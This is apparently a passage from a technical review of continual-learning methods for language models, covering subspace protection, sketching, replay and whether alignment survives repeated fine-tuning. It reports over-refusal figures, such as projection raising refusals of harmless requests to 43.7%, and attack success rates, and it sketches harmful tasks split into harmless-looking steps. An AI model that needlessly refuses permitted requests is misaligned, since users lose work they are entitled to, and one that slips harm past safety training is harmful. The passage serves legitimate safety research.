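$$\Delta W_i=C_iP_i$$

The $r$ rows of $P_i$ are input directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. They form the task's carrier. The coefficients $C_i$ determine how the layer's output changes along each direction. The method then works as follows:

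1. The next task starts with the previous task's carrier and with coefficients of zero. One penalty discourages the change in the carrier from overlapping with the previous carrier, and another shrinks the coefficients so that the task uses fewer directions.
2. The program stores each task's carrier and coefficients. To merge them, it stacks all the carriers into one matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions that best cover them. These form a shared carrier.
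3. It rotates the shared carrier to match the latest task's carrier, $P_T$, as closely as possible, a step called Procrustes alignment. The result is $P_0$.
4. It combines the tasks as

$$\Delta W=\frac{C_1+\dots+C_T}{T}P_0+\omega_1C_1(P_1-P_0)+\dots+\omega_TC_T(P_T-P_0)$$

The first term (which the program also multiplies by a fixed scaling factor) contains what the tasks share. The others are residuals, which contain the ways in which each task's carrier differs from the shared one. Their weights are

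$$\omega_i=\frac{1}{1+d_i/\bar d}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between $P_i$ and $P_0$ and $\bar d$ is the average distance. A residual at the average distance keeps half its size, and one at twice that distance keeps a third.

The rotation is necessary because singular value decomposition finds a subspace but not the right axes within it. If it returns the correct plane with its axes turned by 90 degrees, coefficients meant for one direction act along the other. Without the rotation, the average score on four tasks fell from 80.1% to 55.6%, and two of the three orders of 15 tasks ended at zero.

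The choice of shared directions favors those that many tasks use. Every carrier has directions of length 1, so a direction that ten tasks use has ten times the energy of a direction that only one uses, however important that one task is. The shared carrier is therefore likely to leave out an unusual task's directions, and the task's residual then shrinks because it lies far from the shared carrier.

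The table gives average final scores for Llama-2-7B-chat, in percent. SuperNI is a mixture of generation and classification tasks with written instructions.

| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks | SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 76.0 | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| O-LoRA | 77.2 | 73.5 | 25.9 |
| ChainLoRA | 80.1 | 75.5 | 33.8 |
| SAPT, with replay | 81.1 | 81.9 | 50.9 |

ChainLoRA had the best average of the methods without replay on 15 tasks and on SuperNI. Replacing its merging rule with a simpler one lowered its score by 5.0 points on four tasks, 2.3 on 15 and 1.3 on SuperNI, so the merging rule helped least on the harder sequences. The model also lost one skill completely, which the averages don't show. SST-2, the set of film reviews, was the second task in one SuperNI order, and the model's score on it was zero by the sixth task. In the other order, it was the eighth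 task, and the final score was zero.

A larger model didn't solve the problem. After 15 tasks, scores on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 15.4 points in a 13-billion-parameter model and 2.7 points in a 3-billion-parameter model, though the two come from different model families.

The merge also may not free much room, because the residuals still point along every task's own directions. Merging 15 adapters of rank 8 can produce an update that occupies up to 120 directions, as many as the separate adapters did. The merged model runs without extra adapters, but the program must keep all the old carriers and coefficients for future merges. ChainLoRA avoids filling a protected subspace mainly because its training penalty depends only on the latest carrier. This also leaves older tasks with little direct protection.

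### Folding updates into the weights

NuSA-CL, the method that *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* introduced in October 2025, keeps no separate record of past updates. Before each task, it decomposes the current weight matrix and sets aside the strongest directions, which together hold 95% of the squared size of the weights. From the remainder it takes up to 128 input directions $V_n$ and output directions $U_n$, freezes them, and trains only the small matrix $M$ in

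$$\Delta W=U_nMV_n^{\top}$$

It then adds the update to the weights and decomposes the new matrix before the next task. As in Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning, later updates can overwrite any direction that isn't among the new matrix's strongest.

The theoretical guarantee is weak because it limits the inner product between the old weights and the update, which can be zero even when the responses to old inputs change. The stated limit is also too small. If all the weak singular values are equal and $M$ is the identity matrix, the inner product exceeds the limit by a factor of $\sqrt r$, or about 11 at rank 128.

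With this method, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, averaged 82.8% accuracy after learning 11 varied image tasks, compared with 79.9% with plain adapters and 83.6% with InfLoRA. Accuracy on most tasks fell by a few points or less after the model learned them. But accuracy on aircraft models, the first task, fell from 49.7% to 35.0%. The original model scored 24.3% on that task, so more than half of the improvement was lost.

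They also split CIFAR-100 into 10, 20 or 50 tasks. The method's final accuracy fell only slightly as the number of tasks grew, from 74.5% with 10 tasks to 73.8% with 20 and 71.9% with 50. CLIP without any further training scored about 66%, and plain fine-tuning ended at 18.9% with 50 tasks.

Over the 11 tasks, the average number of directions outside the 95% cut-off fell from 320.6 to 313.6 in the image encoder's attention output layers and from 200.8 to 193.3 in the text encoder's. Each update could use up to 128 directions, but the count fell by less than one per task, so nearly all the room an update used was available again afterwards.

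The researchers conclude that the free space "shrinks but is never fully depleted", but this follows from how they count it. The strongest 95% of directions always hold at least 95% of the energy, so at least about 5% of directions count as free whatever the model has learned. In the text encoder, which has a width of 512, that leaves at least 25 directions. The count therefore can't show whether a new update would cause damage. The researchers list saturation over much longer sequences and selective forgetting as open problems.

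### Compressing ten subspaces into 500 directions

Compression keeps every update in the record but protects fewer directions for each. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 has ten non-overlapping protected subspaces of 200 directions each. They occupy 2,000 directions and leave room for ten more updates of the same size. If the program pools them and keeps only the 500 directions with the most energy, it frees 1,500 directions, and the layer has room for 17 more updates instead of ten.

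To do this, the program needs to know how much energy each direction carries. Let the columns of $M_i$ be the directions of update $i$, and let $E_i$ be a diagonal matrix of their energies. The program adds up

$$M_1E_1M_1^{\top}+\dots+M_{10}E_{10}M_{10}^{\top}$$

and keeps the 500 strongest eigenvectors. The memory that Saha and colleagues store isn't enough, because it contains directions of equal length without their energies. If the developer has kept samples of the old data, the program could instead pool their activations in the current model and decompose those, which would also bring outdated directions up to date.

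Now suppose that nine of the updates concern common requests and the tenth concerns a behaviour that occurs in one input in 1,000. Each input has an energy of 1. Within each update, 50 strong directions hold 90% of the energy and 150 weak ones share the rest. For 1,000 pooled inputs, 111 from each common update and one rare input, the energies are:

| Directions | Number | Energy of each |
|---|---|---|
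| Common updates, strong | 450 | 2.0 |
| Common updates, weak | 1,350 | 0.074 |
| Rare behaviour, strong | 50 | 0.018 |
| Rare behaviour, weak | 150 | 0.0007 |

The program keeps all 450 strong common directions and fills the other 50 places with weak common ones. This preserves 90% of the total energy but none of the rare behaviour, because even the strongest rare direction ranks below the weakest common one. A threshold of 99.9% wouldn't help, because the 1,800 common directions reach it by themselves.

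Energy measures how often and how strongly inputs use a direction, but not how much harm a wrong answer would do. Shutting down equipment after a rare alarm or refusing an unusual dangerous request may matter more than all the common requests together.

The developer could rescale the energies so that every update has the same total. The program would then keep the 50 strongest directions of all ten updates, including the rare one. Schwarz and colleagues normalize their importance values for a similar reason, to protect every task equally. But rescaling doesn't help a rare behaviour that is a small part of a larger update. The developer would have to identify that behaviour, give it a separate subspace, and exclude that subspace from compression.

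Lowering the energy threshold raises the same problem within each update. With the energies above, a 95% threshold protects 125 of an update's 200 directions, and a 90% threshold protects 50. The lower threshold frees 60% of the protected directions but doubles the unprotected energy, from 5% to 10%. Each of the 75 freed directions carries little energy, so old inputs that depend on them are also likely to be unusual.

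### Sketching past gradients

A sketch is a small summary of a large matrix that a program can update without storing the whole matrix. Min, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *SketchOGD*, use one to limit the storage that orthogonal gradient descent needs. The sketch is a matrix $Y$ with one row per model parameter and a fixed number of columns $k$. For each old gradient $g$, the program draws a vector $z$ of $k$ random numbers and updates

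$$Y\;\leftarrow\;Y+gz^{\top}$$

Each column of the sketch is a random mixture of all past gradients. Before the next task, the program finds the directions that the columns span and removes them from new updates. If the old gradients span no more than $k$ dimensions, the sketch captures them almost surely. If they span more, the protected space cannot grow beyond $k$ dimensions, and further gradients cause leakage instead.

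For a model with 7 billion parameters, a sketch of 1,000 columns takes up 14 terabytes at two bytes per number. That is still a lot, but storing 200 full gradients from each of 1,000 updates would take 2.8 petabytes. Min and colleagues report that the method tended to do better than other compressed versions of orthogonal gradient descent that used the same amount of storage.

Min and colleagues measure the error as the squared length of the unprotected part of each old gradient, added up over all the old examples. For a sketch with 500 columns, their theorem limits the expected error to about twice the gradients' total squared length outside their 250 strongest directions. They chose this measure because they consider frequent directions more important to preserve. The total error can therefore be low even when a rare behaviour has lost nearly all its protection. Sketching also makes it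 difficult to retire the protection for a single update, because the sketch mixes updates together and removing one requires knowing its separate contribution.

Cheng and colleagues summarize each task's gradients with a different kind of sketch, called Frequent Directions. When the sketch is full, the program subtracts the same amount of energy from every direction and reuses the slots of any that reach zero. This saves memory within a task, but the historical subspace still grows from one task to the next.

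### Distilling into another network

Schwarz and colleagues' progress and compress method uses two networks, an unprotected active column and a protected knowledge base. The active column learns each new task and can use features from the knowledge base, whose weights stay fixed during this stage. After learning, the method transfers the task to the knowledge base by distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. The program can then reset the active column for the next task.

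Resetting preserved the ability to learn. After training on five other Atari games, the active column reached 128% of the score of a network trained only on the new game, compared with 101% without resetting. These are the active column's scores before compression, so they don't show how much the knowledge base retained.

The knowledge base is never reset, so it still has to forget older tasks to make room for new ones. A developer could distil the knowledge base into a new network, which would not need the old protected subspaces and would have none of the damage from long training. But this requires inputs that cover everything worth keeping, and a behaviour that appears in one input in 1,000 would again have little influence on training. For a large language model, distilling all general abilities could also be very expensive.

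### Replaying old data or adding parameters

Replay protects old behaviour without reserving any directions, so new updates can use the whole layer. In the ChainLoRA comparison, SAPT, which replays synthetic examples of old tasks, led by 1.0 point on four tasks, 6.4 points on 15 tasks and 17.1 points on SuperNI. SAPT also learns how to combine its adapters, so replay may not account for the whole lead.

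Stored examples take up much less space than stored gradients. Keeping 250 examples of 500 tokens from each of 1,000 updates adds up to 125 million tokens, or roughly half a gigabyte of text. The compute needed to train on them is a bigger constraint. If every update replays all the stored examples once, the thousandth update processes about 250,000 old examples, which is 50 times the number of new ones if each update adds 5,000. If the developer instead replays only 5,000 old examples per update, the thousandth update can include only about five from each past update. Replay is therefore limited too, because a fixed compute budget restricts how much a model can rehearse. Privacy rules or licences may also prevent the developer from keeping the data.

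Adding parameters avoids competition for room by making the model larger. Progressive networks add a complete network for each task and connect it to all the earlier ones. Schwarz and colleagues compared them with fixed-size methods on 50 handwritten alphabets, each seen once:

| Method | Average accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network per alphabet | 88.3% | 5.7 million |
| Progressive networks | 86.5% | 108 million |
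| Progress and compress | 70.3% | 0.66 million |
| Online elastic weight consolidation | 70.0% | 0.45 million |

Growing the network added about 16 points of accuracy but took 164 times as many parameters as progress and compress. Because every new network connects to all the earlier ones, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of tasks. At that rate, 1,000 alphabets would need about 43 billion parameters. Separate networks did slightly better with far fewer parameters, but they can't share what they learn, and the system needs a way to select the right one.

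### Can release keep pace with use?

In a steady state, the layer releases as many directions per update as it newly protects. The number of protected directions then equals the number added per update times the average number of updates each stays protected. A layer of width 4,096 that adds 200 directions per update can therefore protect each for about 20 updates on average. If compression reduces the number added to 50, protection can last about 82 updates on average. Any fixed-size layer can reach a steady state if it forgets fast enough, so the important test is whether protection lasts as long as the behaviour needs it.

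The MESU and NuSA-CL experiments do not establish that a large language model can keep its chosen old skills and learn equally well over hundreds of updates, though MESU comes closest. Bonnet and colleagues derive a stable level of uncertainty for MESU, and their network could still learn after 200 tasks. But the derivation assumes that the curvature stays constant, and the network reached that stable level by letting old tasks fade according to age. NuSA-CL recovers nearly all the room each update uses, but its count of free directions was still falling after 11 tasks, and its longest test had 50.

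Permanent protection makes the balance harder to reach. If each update protects 200 of the layer's 4,096 directions and another 500 must never be released, each update's protection can last for about 18 updates. With 3,000 permanently protected directions, it can last for only about five.

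## Whether a model can keep its alignment and go on learning

Alignment is the behaviour developers are most likely to want protected for a model's whole life. Protecting it once takes up a fixed amount of room in a layer, however many updates follow, but permanently protecting every later safety fix and new skill takes up more with each update, until the layer is full.

### A fixed cost and a growing cost

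Suppose a layer has $d$ input directions and alignment uses $r$ of them. The developer protects these $r$ directions before the first update and never protects any more. If $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 200$, then 3,896 directions (95%) are free at the first update and still free at the thousandth.

Under a growing-cost policy, the developer also protects what the updates teach. If each update adds $q$ new directions, then after $t$ updates the layer has

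$$d-r-qt$$

free directions left. Suppose every update contains a new skill that needs 200 new directions and a safety patch (extra training that corrects one unsafe behaviour) that needs 10:

| What the developer protects | Protected directions after 10 updates | After 100 updates | Updates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original alignment | 200 | 200 | No limit |
| Original alignment and patches | 300 | 1,200 | 389 |
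| Original alignment, patches and skills | 2,300 | Full | 18 |

Protecting alignment once is therefore unlikely to stop a model from learning, but protecting everything would soon do so. Protecting only the patches would fill the layer more slowly, in about seven and a half years at one patch a week or 13 months at one a day.

Protecting 5% of directions can slow learning by more than 5%. If the 200 protected directions hold half of a new task's squared gradient, the first training step makes only about half the normal progress. This is plausible, because Saliencro and colleagues found that the input directions that old image tasks used most also held most of a new task's energy. But this slowdown doesn't grow with the number of updates, so if a model under this policy learns steadily worse, long training itself is a more likely cause.

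Protecting only a fixed set of alignment directions doesn't protect new skills from one another, so the developer has to rehearse them or accept some forgetting. This policy also assumes that alignment occupies a few directions that a program can find, that these directions stay the same as the model changes, and that protecting behaviour on recorded inputs also protects it in new situations. If the directions move or new situations need new protection, the developer has to keep adding directions, which leaves the model less room to learn.

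### Does alignment have directions of its own?

Some evidence suggests that a few directions matter a great deal for alignment. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who removed a single direction from the internal activations of each of 13 open models and nearly eliminated their refusals of harmful requests. Later studies found several such directions, or a more distributed pattern, and refusal is only one part of alignment.

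Guo and colleagues use a method called SafeAnchor to find safety directions among the parameters of a low-rank adapter. It calculates the gradient for each of 500 safety examples and keeps the directions that hold 90% of the gradients' energy. A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, and 500 gradients span at most 500 directions, so the method reserves less than 0.4% of the adapter's dimensions. Guo and colleagues report that the energy falls off sharply from one direction to the next and take this as confirmation that safety is low-dimensional. The small sample would have kept the number of directions low anyway, although they say they checked that the method is robust to sample size.

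Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such directions are specific to safety. For each of five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, they subtracted the original model's weights from the aligned model's and treated the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then trained the aligned model on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers. If the directions were specific to safety, a larger share of the weight update should have been along them in the harmful training than in the maths training. But the share was the same for both, and no higher than along random directions.

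Confining an update to the candidate directions preserved more of the improvement in maths than confining it to the same number of random directions, but it also preserved more of the harm. When Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the update's candidate directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. They also compared the main directions of different updates and found that those from harmful training overlapped more with those from maths training than with those from the reversal of alignment.

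For example, training on the mixed data raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's maths accuracy from 47% to 60%. The part of the update along the top quarter of candidate directions alone raised it to 53%, nearly half of the gain. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit the conclusion less well. The full update raised its harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.30 to 1.96. The top quarter of candidate directions alone gave 1.56 and a random quarter gave about 1.40, with the same maths accuracy of 75%. In that model, the candidate directions seem to account for a disproportionate share of the harm, though the differences are small.

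Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that defences based on subspaces face fundamental limits. This is a strong argument against filtering the harm out of a finished update. Protecting alignment in advance requires less, because the protected directions must include those that safety uses, but other tasks can use them too. This overlap does mean that protection leaves less room to learn new tasks. The gradients that Guo and colleagues use may also pick out different directions from those found by comparing weights.

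### Directions that move

Sun and colleagues directly test whether protected directions stay useful, but their method preserves general ability during safety training, whereas a developer who wants to keep a model aligned has to preserve safety during later training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 safety examples in at most two stages, first supervised training and then direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The method calculates one gradient on helpfulness data and one on truthfulness data, then projects each safety gradient away from both, so it protects only two dimensions out of billions.

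After both stages, Qwen's instruction-following score was 64.0 with the projection and 51.9 without it, compared with 64.3 originally. Its score for rejecting harmful requests was also slightly higher with the projection (97.1 against 95.5). On Llama, the projection again preserved instruction following better (57.7 against 43.3), but it interfered with the safety training. One safety score rose from 15.8 to only 45.8 with the projection, compared with 59.4 without it.

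The two directions quickly became outdated. In the preference-training stage on Qwen, the program normally recalculated them every five steps, and the model then scored 3.35% on a hard factual test, almost the same as its original 3.33%. When the program kept the initial directions throughout, the model scored 1.50%, no better than the 1.57% without any projection. The general-knowledge score, however, was higher with the fixed directions. Gradients can also change faster than the input directions that gradient projection memory stores. Still, a developer can't assume that directions measured once will protect a behaviour through even one round of training.

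Recalculating the protected directions doesn't have to use up more room if the program discards the old ones. Alssum and colleagues tested a method called A-GEM that needs only one direction at a time, the average gradient on stored safety examples, which it recalculates at every step. If the new task's gradient has a negative dot product with this average, the program removes the conflicting part. But Alssum and colleagues got better results by using the stored examples to train the model to reproduce its original outputs.

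SafeAnchor merges the old and new directions instead. After each update, Guo and colleagues measure the safety directions again, put them next to the old ones, and keep enough directions to cover 90% of the combined energy. If every measurement finds $k$ directions unrelated to the old ones, the number of protected directions changes as

$$k_{\text{new}}=0.9\,(k_{\text{old}}+k)$$

and levels off at $9k$. Even with 500 new directions each time, that is 4,500, or 3.4% of the adapter's dimensions, so the cost stops growing. The price is that old protection fades. The rule can also discard directions when nothing has changed. All the stored directions have length 1, so the program can't tell which of them matter most, and merging two identical sets drops 10% of the directions arbitrarily. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the merge may lose old safety directions.

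Safety training can also change which directions a model relies on to refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. In the original Llama-3-8B, removing this direction eliminated 69% of refusals. After three updates with stored refusals mixed in, they measured the direction again, and removing the new direction eliminated only 6%. Protecting the original refusal direction after such updates might therefore preserve something the model hardly uses. They tested 60 prompts and one layer, so a direction in another layer could account for the remaining refusals.

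On Mistral-7B, the refusal direction turned about as far during unprotected training as during training that mixed in stored refusals, but the attack success rate was 69.6% without the stored refusals and 1.0% with them. How far a direction has moved is therefore a poor measure of whether the model is still safe.

### Old inputs and new situations

Gradient projection guarantees that the model's responses stay the same only for recorded inputs and combinations of them. Suppose a chat model has learned to refuse requests for malicious software, and a later update teaches it to run commands on a user's computer. A harmful task might then arrive as a series of harmless-looking steps, mixed with output from other programs. These inputs could lie largely outside the protected subspace, so the model could behave unsafely even if every protected response were unchanged. The developer would have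 to write a patch for the new setting and protect that too.

Safety training carries over to some new inputs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored 500 prompts from one data set and used them to train the model both on written answers and on the original model's outputs. They tested the models on four other sets of harmful requests. After three updates, attacks on Mistral succeeded 0.7% to 8.3% of the time, compared with 66% to 76% after unprotected training. But all four sets consisted of fixed requests in English, and the researchers didn't test long conversations, attacks hidden in documents, or attacks that adapt to the model. Because they used replay, their results don't show that projection would generalize equally well. Rare safety behaviours are at particular risk if the developer compresses the protected subspace.

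### Three new domains

Guo and colleagues compared SafeAnchor with other methods over updates on medicine, law and code, using 5,000 examples for each. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over five runs. The safety score combines refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, and the last column is the average score on tests of the three new domains.

| Training method | Safety | New domains |
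|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain adapters | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Plain adapters with 10% safety data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor preserved most of the safety score and about 95% of the improvement on the new domains. On Mistral-7B, its final safety score was 82.6, compared with 39.2 for plain adapters. O-LoRA's poor result isn't surprising, because the method separates new adapters from one another, and the original safety training isn't one of them.

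These are the best results for a method that protects safety directions, but projection may not be the only cause. SafeAnchor relaxes the projection in layers where safety seems less important. Its output penalty and safety replay may also have helped, although the replay was needed after only three of the 15 updates. The safety score also doesn't count needless refusals.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that projection can make a model needlessly refuse many more requests. They tested Safe LoRA, which projects a finished update onto the directions that alignment training changed. On Llama-3-8B it lowered attack success from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals of difficult harmless requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same setting it didn't improve Mistral's safety. They didn't measure how well the models performed the new tasks after the projection, so the projection may simply have weakened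 the updates.

### Selecting training examples by gradient size

Bach and colleagues tested a method that reserves no directions. They hypothesized that the examples with the largest gradients damage alignment the most. For each batch, the method discards examples with an unusually high or low loss and calculates the gradient of each remaining example. It then trains on the examples whose gradient size is closest to the median, about a fifth of the batch.

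They updated three models on general instructions, maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Each cell below gives two percentages, the attack success rate averaged over the four stages and then the average accuracy on the last three tasks, each measured just after the model learned it. The accuracy figures come from their scores for each stage, which don't include elastic weight consolidation.

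| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 36.7 / 62.5 | 44.2 / 51.3 | 16.6 / 63.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 / – | 40.2 / – | 14.1 / – |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 / 58.9 | 23.3 / 50.2 | 6.8 / 64.8 |
| Selection by gradient size | 10.2 / 64.2 | 18.3 / 50.8 | 6.0 / 61.3 |

Elastic weight consolidation cut attack success by more than half on Qwen2.5 but by less than a tenth on Llama. Bach and colleagues write that it made Llama less safe, but their figures on this test don't support that. Llama's rate rose on a second set of attacks, from 27.8% to 31.0%, but that is within the variation between runs. With the tasks in two other orders, Llama's attack success rate with elastic weight consolidation was 15.5% and 12.8%, so the contrast between the two models may depend partly on task order. Bach and colleagues also describe the penalty as designed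 for parameters that matter to tasks, so it may never have protected safety properly.

Selecting examples by gradient size gave the lowest attack success rate on all three models. Random selection gave rates of 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so using less data explains only part of the benefit. Limiting the size of each gradient step also helped much less, with a rate of 31.2% on Qwen2.5, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the size of the steps.

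Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients in the general instruction data mostly had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. Aligned models tend to give long answers, so a very short target produces a large error. This suggests that the selection may make tasks with short answers harder to learn. Accuracy on the multiple-choice medical questions was lower with the selection than with unprotected training on all three models, by 1.8 to 4.3 points. But reading comprehension also has short answers, and both Qwen models scored about six points higher on it with the selection.

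The method never runs out of free dimensions, which makes it attractive for long sequences of updates. But it takes about 50% more training time and doesn't guarantee that any particular safety behaviour will survive, so small losses could still add up.

### Locking in mistakes

Protection that works also preserves whatever is wrong with the original alignment. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments illustrate this well. They compared two ways of using the same 500 stored prompts while a model learned coding, German summarization and science questions. One trains the model to reproduce the original model's outputs, and the other trains it on written answers. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the share of difficult harmless requests that the model refused, in percent, averaged over three task orders:

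| Training method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 / 13.0 | 5.8 / 72.4 |
| Unprotected | 69.6 / 3.9 | 38.3 / 11.1 |
| Reproducing the original outputs | 46.7 / 18.1 | 4.9 / 74.9 |
| Training on written answers | 1.0 / 66.4 | 1.2 / 77.2 |

The original Mistral model complied with more than half of the harmful requests, and the original Llama model refused nearly three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Training the models to reproduce their original outputs preserved both faults almost unchanged. Unprotected training made Llama less safe but also removed most of its needless refusals, so the protection prevented an improvement as well as a loss of safety. The protection did little harm to new learning, as scores on the new tasks were similar with every training method.

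Protection can also block deliberate corrections. If a correction concerns inputs like those the developer protected, most of its gradient lies in the protected subspace, so projection removes most of the gradient. Selection that drops examples with large gradients can block corrections too, because a correction to the model's values would consist mainly of examples that strongly contradict its current answers, and these tend to produce large gradients.

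A developer who finds a mistake in the protected behaviour can lift the protection, correct the mistake and protect the revised behaviour. This is possible because projections, penalties and filters are part of the training program and don't constrain the weights once someone switches them off. For the same reason, these methods offer no defence against someone who has a copy of the weights and trains it without them. Revision is even easier when the developer keeps the desired behaviour as written examples, which can be edited. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado lowered the share of harmful prompts in the stored set from 70% to 50%, Mistral's refusals of difficult harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points, but attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

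This reply works only if the developer notices the mistake. Safety tests often reflect the same judgements as the safety training, so a model with a mistaken value could pass them all. Also, if safety is as entangled with general learning as Ponkshe and colleagues found, the directions behind a mistaken refusal also support correct refusals and ordinary skills. Lifting the protection to correct the mistake would leave those open to change too.

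Under a growing-cost policy, the correction takes more work the later it is made. The developer may have protected many of the same directions for later skills, and would then also have to lift that protection and repair any damage to those skills. If long training has reduced the model's ability to learn, it may be slow to learn the correction even with all protection removed.

Some defences are harder to undo because they change the model itself before later training starts. Vaccine, which Guo and colleagues included in their comparison, makes a model's internal representations resistant to small disturbances, so the developer has no constraint to switch off. Returning to an earlier copy of the model would avoid the problem but lose every skill learned since.

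### Safety and learning over longer sequences

None of these fine-tuning experiments measured safety and new learning together over more than four updates. Suresh and Hariharan tracked safety through 10,000 edits and found that it fell sharply after about 5,000, but each edit changed only one fact and their method did not specifically protect safety.

Four updates are too few to tell whether a method reduces a model's ability to learn by a fixed amount or by more with each update. In the example at the start of this section, a developer who protects everything has used 1,040 of the layer's 4,096 directions, or 25%, after four updates. One of the small networks that Saha and colleagues trained still learned almost as well as joint training when its memory was 78% full. A method that leaves no room after 18 updates could therefore look harmless after four.

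Short sequences also don't show how fast safety will erode. SafeAnchor retained 93.2% of Llama's original safety score after three updates. If every update removed the same share of the remaining score, only about half the original would be left after 30 updates and a tenth after 100. The replay step is meant to prevent this, but three updates are too few to tell whether it would. Without protection, safety erodes irregularly. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's task orders, Mistral's attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 59.2%, 72.5% and then 76.2%. In another, it rose to 72.9% after two updates and fell to 57.9% after the third.

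A more informative experiment would run for at least a hundred updates and compare no protection, protection with fixed overhead and protection with growing overhead. At regular intervals, the researchers would measure attack success and needless refusals, and repeat the earlier test of learning on temporary copies with the protection on and off. They would also train another temporary copy on a deliberate correction to one protected behaviour. The number of examples it needs and the damage to other behaviour would show how firmly the protection has locked in the original alignment.
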